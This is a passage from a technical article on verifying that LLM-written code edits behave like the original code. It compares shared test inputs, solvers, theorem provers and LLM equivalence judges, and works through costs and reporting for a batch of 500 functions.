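All six inputs are tiny. Trying every order of [1, 0] and checking whether each accepted order moved every element would have found the derangement bug immediately. The six cases are therefore good evidence that such properties are worth writing down, but weaker evidence that they are worth proving, since testing them would probably have exposed the same bugs.

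### The argument over proof-based benchmarks

Amrollahi and colleagues want to keep using tests, but they argue that tests are becoming less able to distinguish between models. On a sample of 20 Verina tasks, for instance, the newest Claude model they tried passed the tests for every task. Proofs would also cover the inputs that tests leave out.

*SWE-Proof* supports the complaint about tests. Ma and colleagues built specifications for all 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks, and they also had Claude Opus 4.8 attempt the tasks without them. Its patches passed the hidden tests on 85.0% of tasks. LLM auditors then looked for inputs on which each patch behaved differently from the developers' fix, and the success rate fell to 58.2%. Some of those differences may be harmless.

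Specifications can be wrong too. Amrollahi and colleagues argue that a specification is a single written statement, so reviewers can disagree about whether it is the right one but not about what it means. The purpose of a test suite is harder to review because it is spread across many examples. This argument is reasonable, but half of CLEVER's specifications had arguable errors even after people had reviewed them. Tests don't have a clearly better record, since OpenAI's reviews found about three in ten SWE-bench Pro tasks broken.

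Ordinary tests can find some specification mistakes quickly. *Certified Program Synthesis with a Multi-Modal Verifier* (2026) checked, for example, whether specifications accept known correct outputs and allow only one output per input. The tests exposed 13 defective specifications in Verina in nine minutes and 18 in CLEVER. Sosso and colleagues later found 80 in CLEVER, so such tests are a good first step but miss many defects. *Vero* (2026), a benchmark for building verified software, also lets an agent submit a proof that a specification is faulty, for instance because no program could satisfy it.

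Another concern is the work needed to write specifications. Amrollahi and colleagues answer that benchmark developers write each specification once and can then reuse it for every new model. An evaluator checking a single edit doesn't get this benefit.

The most serious doubt concerns specifications written with knowledge of the answer, such as those in *SWE-Proof*, which an LLM wrote with access to the developers' fix and the hidden tests. When Claude Opus 4.8 received these specifications, its patches passed the hidden tests on 94.0% to 96.2% of tasks, depending on the proof tool. When it had to write its own specifications and verify code against them, the rate was 83.8% to 85.6%, about the same as with no specification.

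The benefit therefore came from the information in the specification rather than from proving. Part of that information was where to make the edit, and giving that location alone raised the rate from 85.0% to 88.2%.

Ma and colleagues also had LLM auditors judge specifications that Claude Opus 4.8 wrote from the bug report and the old code alone. On average, 56% passed. The most common fault, in 42.5% of cases, was leaving out part of the behaviour the task required. A proof against an incomplete specification can be valid even if the patch doesn't fix the whole bug.

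Much real code also has no agreed specification. Even among CLEVER's small tasks, Sosso and colleagues found 13 whose descriptions allow a reasonable reading that differs from the official one. Rust's documentation likewise did not specify which match its binary search should return.

Other edits have no effect that a specification of preconditions and results can capture. Ma and colleagues' method failed for this reason on 22 of 266 Python tasks from SWE-bench Pro. Most of these edits only renamed or moved code. A proof of correctness can't distinguish the old version from the new one after such an edit, but an equivalence check can still show whether the edit accidentally changed anything else.

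## Choosing a method, budgeting it and reporting the result

Running shared test inputs takes so much less effort than a proof that it makes sense to do it for every edit. What to do with the edits that pass depends first on what the result is for.

### Ranking models or accepting an edit

A check that misses some differences can still be used to rank models if it misses about the same share for every model. In the refactoring experiment by Dristi and Dwyer, Codestral broke 35.1% of the code it edited and GPT-4o broke 18.6%. Tests that missed 22% of each model's broken edits would give rates of 27.4% and 14.5%, which are too low but in the right order.

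Tests can rank two models in the wrong order when the models' true rates of broken edits are close and the tests miss a larger share of one model's broken edits. In the same experiment, Qwen-2.5 broke 22.0% of its refactorings and Olmo-3 broke 21.7%. If the tests missed 25% of Qwen's broken edits but only 20% of Olmo's, the measured rates would be 16.5% and 17.4%, and Olmo would wrongly look worse. Even the true gap between these two is smaller than the sampling error, which is about three points either way with roughly 590 refactorings per model. Miss rates could differ because one model saw the tests in training, or because a stronger model's remaining faults are subtler. Excluding runs that time out can also change the order if one model causes more time-outs than the other.

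The evaluator can take a random sample of, say, 50 edits per model that passed the shared tests and put them through a stricter check. If that check finds errors at similar rates across the models, the ranking based on the shared tests can stand.

Someone deciding whether to merge one particular edit can't rely on errors averaging out, so the effort spent on checking should depend on how much harm a missed difference could do. A wrong index in a throwaway script wastes a few minutes, while the same mistake in a payment system could cost far more than any of the checks.

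### A decision procedure for one edit

1. Write down the comparison rule and run the reference twice to check that the rule is stable.
2. Run the existing tests, then the shared inputs. For a refactoring, one mismatch on a valid input settles the matter.
3. If the set of valid inputs is small enough, run all of them. If every output matches, no further check is necessary.
4. If a missed difference would be cheap to repair, stop here and report what the inputs covered.
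5. Otherwise, choose a further check that suits the code, using the table below.
6. If the tool returns "unknown", try a narrower claim, such as shorter arrays or one function at a time. More computing time often adds little. What remains undecided goes to a person.

| The edited code | Next check | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Short integer code without loops | SMT solver | Wide multiplications and divisions can cause time-outs |
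| Loops over inputs with a small maximum size | Bounded model checker | Covers nothing above the maximum |
| Loops over inputs of any size | Theorem prover, with an AI agent writing the proof | A person has to review the theorem |
| A few changed lines in a large program | Regression verification | Fails if the edit changes the pattern of loops or calls |
| Complicated pointers | Bounded model checker on small structures, tests under a memory checker | Larger structures remain untested |
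| Calls to databases, networks or libraries without a model | Shared inputs with recorded responses | Covers only responses that somebody recorded |
| Floating-point arithmetic | Shared inputs with a measured tolerance | No guarantee for other inputs |
| Several threads | Many repeated runs | A rare clash may never occur |

An edit can fall into several rows. If a function fetches records from a database and then sorts them, the evaluator can test the fetching with recorded responses and separately prove that the edited sorting code behaves like the original.

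The LLM's first binary search fails at the second step if the inputs include repeated values. The corrected version, `leftmost`, passes that step. If its callers never give it more than 16 elements, a bounded model checker can complete the equivalence check. A library function that accepts arrays of any length needs the theorem prover.

The size of the code also affects how much can be proved. *Cost-Efficient Theorem Proving via Agent Orchestration in Program Verification* (2026) tested a proving agent on five Lean benchmarks. The agent solved up to 100% of the tasks in benchmarks made of single functions, but 60.5% of those in Vero, which consists of whole repositories. For a large edit, it is therefore better to prove the few functions where a mistake would do serious harm than to try to prove everything.

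### Why shared inputs come first

A prover can't prove that a broken edit behaves like the original. It may find a counterexample, but it may also use up its budget and return nothing, and then the evaluator can't tell whether the edit is wrong or the proof is hard. Running both programs on shared test inputs first removes most of the broken edits in milliseconds and supplies a counterexample for each. The fuzzing tool DIFUZZI by Dristi and Dwyer can stop at the first disagreement, so broken edits often take less time to test than good ones.

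Lin and Chen (2026) used this order to build a benchmark in *OEIS-Equiv*. They had DeepSeek-V4-Pro write Lean programs for number sequences and compared each one with an existing program for the same sequence on 207 inputs. They then drew 200 of the pairs that agreed and proved all 200 equivalent in Lean. If they didn't discard any pairs, few or none of the programs that passed the 207 tests were wrong. However, these functions take a single whole number, which makes them unusually easy to test.

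Their results also suggest trying a few short scripts built from Lean's automatic proof commands after running the shared test inputs and before using an agent. Such scripts proved 21 of the 200 pairs, and one of them, a single line long, proved 17 on its own. Six models, each with one attempt and no feedback from Lean, proved at most 3, though the three general-purpose models typically spent 60,000 to 114,000 tokens on a task. The agent should therefore be able to run Lean and read the error messages.

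### A budget for 500 small functions

Suppose an LLM has edited 500 small functions, the evaluator tests each one on 2,000 inputs, and each run takes one millisecond. Running the original and edited versions takes 500 × 2,000 × 2 × 0.001 = 2,000 CPU-seconds, or about 33 minutes on one processor core.

If 26.4% of the edits fail, as in the refactoring experiment, 132 drop out and 368 remain. For the proofs, some available figures come from the C-to-Rust tool R2C2, which averaged $2.91 and 23.3 minutes per translation and left 5.8% of its translations undecided.

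| Stage | Edits | Cost | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared inputs | 500 | 2,000 CPU-seconds | 132 differ |
| Proof attempts | 368 | About $1,070 and 143 hours of agent time | 347 settled, 21 undecided |
| Review by a person | 21 | 10.5 hours at half an hour each | Accept, reject or rewrite |

The proofs don't depend on one another, so twenty agents working in parallel would finish the 143 hours of work in a little over seven hours. The reviewer's time could easily cost more than the proofs.

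Without the shared inputs, all 500 edits would go to the prover, which would cost about $1,455 and take about 194 hours. The inputs save roughly $380 and 51 hours, and probably more, because the calculation uses the average price for failed proof attempts.

These rates come from different kinds of code and only illustrate the arithmetic. The failure rate is from Python refactorings by older models, and the proof costs are from Rust translations of C programs that averaged 13 lines. Other experiments found proof costs of the same order. *TLA-Verus* (2026) reports $1.67 and $2.07 per proof for two ways of preparing the same 500 tasks. In *Growing an Agent/Prover Interface* (2026), Anthropic's Sonnet and Opus models cost $1.44 to $2.63 and took 7 to 11 minutes per attempt on five project-scale tasks, but their success rate was only 60% to 70%. At that rate, 110 to 147 of the 368 edits would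 go to the reviewer. A real budget should use rates from a trial of about 20 functions.

A better model makes the proof stage more expensive because fewer of its edits fail the shared inputs. If 10% fail, 450 remain, and proving them costs about $1,310. Slower code instead increases testing's share of the budget. At one second per run, 2,000 inputs for every function would take 23 days of processor time, so the evaluator would probably use fewer inputs.

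A $2.91 proof attempt on a surviving edit is worth paying for if a missed difference would cost more than about $100. This estimate assumes that the shared inputs catch 92% of broken edits, as DIFUZZI did with separately written programs. The 132 failures would then imply about 143 broken edits, so about 11 of the 368 surviving edits, or 3%, would be broken. If a person also has to spend $100 of working time on the preconditions and the theorem, the threshold rises to about $3,400. Both figures assume that the proof attempt would catch every broken edit, so the true thresholds are somewhat higher.

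### Asking an LLM for a verdict

Another screen is to show an LLM both programs and ask whether they are equivalent. This takes one model call per pair and no test environment. Researchers have found that the accuracy of its answers varies a lot with the code and the model.

EquiBench, by Li and colleagues, has 400 program pairs in each of six categories, and half the pairs are equivalent. They include C programs with code removed by a compiler, GPU programs with reorganised loops, machine code from an automatic optimiser, and Python solutions to contest problems. Of the 17 models tested, o3-mini did best with 78.0% correct, where guessing would give 50%. The best score on the GPU programs was 62.3%. When Li and colleagues deleted either of two instructions that make threads wait for each other, o3-mini still called the pair equivalent, although each deletion lets threads read or overwrite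 data at the wrong time.

*LLMs are Brittle to Simple Code Transformations* (Oza, Govil and colleagues, 2025) introduced CETBench, which tests whether small code changes make an LLM misjudge whether two programs are equivalent. The benchmark starts with pairs of contest programs and applies one to five changes, such as renaming a variable or swapping the branches of an if-statement. Each change has a version that keeps the program's behaviour and a version that breaks it, and the contest's tests confirm which is which. Qwen2.5-Coder, a small model, correctly classified every pair of identical programs before the changes. When one copy was given breaking changes, it detected only 30.5% of them, compared with 93.0% for GPT-5.1.

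GPT-5.1 did worse on pairs of different correct solutions to the same problem. It classified only about 54% of them as equivalent, even before any changes. Part of the reason may be that CETBench leaves out the problem description, so the judge has no information about which inputs are valid. An LLM judge needs to be given the comparison rule, just as a fuzzer does.

In *Evaluating Language Models on Cross-Language Code Functional Equivalence*, Sun, Gheyi and Assunção (2026) collected human-written contest programs in C++, Java and Python. Their best judge, o4-mini, accepted 5.5% of the non-equivalent pairs as equivalent for the easiest problems and 33.3% for the hardest. When they had it judge 900 pairs three times each, its answer changed between runs on 162 of them (18%).

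Judges that can explore a whole project do better. In *Agentic Code Reasoning*, Ugare and Chandra (2026) tested an agent using Claude Opus 4.5 on 170 deliberately difficult pairs of patches from SWE-bench Verified. The agent could read the project and its tests but couldn't run them, and it had to predict whether both patches would give the same test results. It was right on 78.2% of the pairs with an ordinary prompt, and on 88.8% with a template that made it state what each patch changes and trace every test. With the template, it needed nearly three times as many steps.

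In one of the paper's examples, the tracing exposed a crash in one of two patches meant to print the last two digits of a year in Django. The patch called `format(year, "04d")`, which looks like a call to Python's built-in function, but the file defines its own `format` that expects a date. The agent missed the crash with the ordinary prompt and found it with the template.

In a second experiment, the agent compared 200 patches written by another agent, half of them correct, with the developers' fixes. With the template it was right on 93.0%, compared with 86.0% for a single model call without access to the project. Both experiments count patches as equivalent if they give the same test results, so the agent isn't marked wrong for missing a difference that the tests also miss.

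An overall accuracy hides which way a judge errs:

| Judge and code | Equivalent pairs recognised | Non-equivalent pairs recognised |
|---|---|---|
| o3-mini, GPU programs | 27.5% | 90.5% |
| o3-mini, machine code | 69.5% | 99.5% |
| GPT-5.1, different contest solutions after small changes | 54.8% | 92.6% |
| o4-mini, contest programs in one language | 80–84% | 83–93% |
| Mistral-7B, contest programs in one language | 100% | 2–3% |
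| Claude Opus 4.5 with the template, difficult patches | 93.0% | 82.9% |

Mistral-7B labelled nearly every pair equivalent, which makes it useless for screening. A judge that errs towards rejection is safer but creates more work. Most of these models are no longer current. More recently, GPT-6.1 Sol got a perfect score in an experiment by Wang, Miltner and Chen, but that experiment included no non-equivalent pairs.

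In the 500-function budget, a judge as accurate as Claude Opus 4.5 in the last row would flag about 9 of the 11 broken edits that survived testing, along with 25 of the 357 good ones. About 2 of the 334 edits it didn't flag would be broken, or 0.6% compared with 3% without the judge. The real benefit would probably be smaller, because differences that 2,000 test inputs miss tend to be hard to see.

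### Why a verdict is weaker evidence

Anyone can run a counterexample, and a small trusted program can check a proof. A bare verdict can't be checked in either way, so how far to trust it depends on how often the judge is wrong about similar code, which the evaluator usually doesn't know. A written explanation helps a reviewer, but it can sound convincing and still contain a false step, as Claude Opus 5.5's explanation of the Mandelbrot edit did.

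An LLM judge's verdict of "not equivalent" is easy to strengthen by asking the judge for an input that shows the difference and running both programs on it. One input that produces different outputs is enough to confirm the verdict, even if the judge is unreliable. Dristi and Dwyer asked three LLM judges for up to 20 inputs meant to show a difference between each pair of programs. On separately written programs, 86% of Kimi K2.5's inputs produced different outputs, compared with 72% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 11% for Qwen 2.5 Coder.

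A verdict of "equivalent" has no such shortcut. Asking more models helps somewhat, but their mistakes overlap. Sun and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Flash 81 pairs that o4-mini had repeatedly misjudged, and all three models disagreed with the label on 24. Some of those labels may be wrong, since the researchers found labelling problems in 17 of the 72 cases they examined closely.

An LLM's verdict on equivalence is most useful for deciding which edits to examine first and for suggesting test inputs. If the stakes justify a proof, an "equivalent" verdict isn't a good reason to skip it.

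### What to report

A reader should be able to work out what the check could have missed. That takes the following information:

- The comparison rule, including the preconditions and the outputs compared.
- The number of distinct inputs and where they came from, and whether anyone used them while writing or selecting the edit.
- The strength of the input set, preferably as a mutation score with the kinds of planted fault.
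- Every excluded run, with the reason.
- All bounds, such as the maximum array length, the number of loop iterations and the time limit.
- The cases that ended without a verdict.
- The components that the result relies on, such as the solver, the compiler, the model of each library function and any axioms.

The conclusion itself can usually fit in one sentence. The numbers and outcomes in these examples are invented, except for the counterexample.

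| Kind of result | Model sentence |
|---|---|
| Counterexample | "On [5, 5, 9] with x = 5, the scan returns 0 and the search returns 1." |
| Shared inputs, chosen by hand or by a guided fuzzer | "No difference found on 2,000 fuzzed inputs, which exposed 46 of 50 planted faults." |
| Shared inputs, drawn at random | "No difference found on 2,000 inputs from distribution D. If the draws are independent, the 95% upper bound on the disagreement rate is 0.15%." |
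| Every valid input | "The outputs match on all 65,536 valid inputs." |
| SMT solver | "Z3 proved that the two functions return the same index for every sorted array of three 32-bit integers." |
| Bounded model checker | "CBMC found no difference on sorted arrays of up to 16 elements, with unwinding assertions on." |
| Theorem prover | "Lean accepted a proof for sorted arrays of any length, using unbounded integers. The proof doesn't cover overflow or the compiler." |
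| No verdict | "The solver reached its 60-second limit, so equivalence remains undecided." |
| LLM judgement | "Model M called the edit equivalent in three of three runs, without a proof." |

A report on a whole batch also needs the count for each outcome. In the example of 500 functions, suppose the prover refutes all 11 broken survivors and leaves 21 good edits undecided. The report would list 143 edits with a counterexample, 336 with a proof and 21 without a verdict. The share of equivalent edits is between 67.2%, if none of the undecided edits is equivalent, and 71.4%, if all are.
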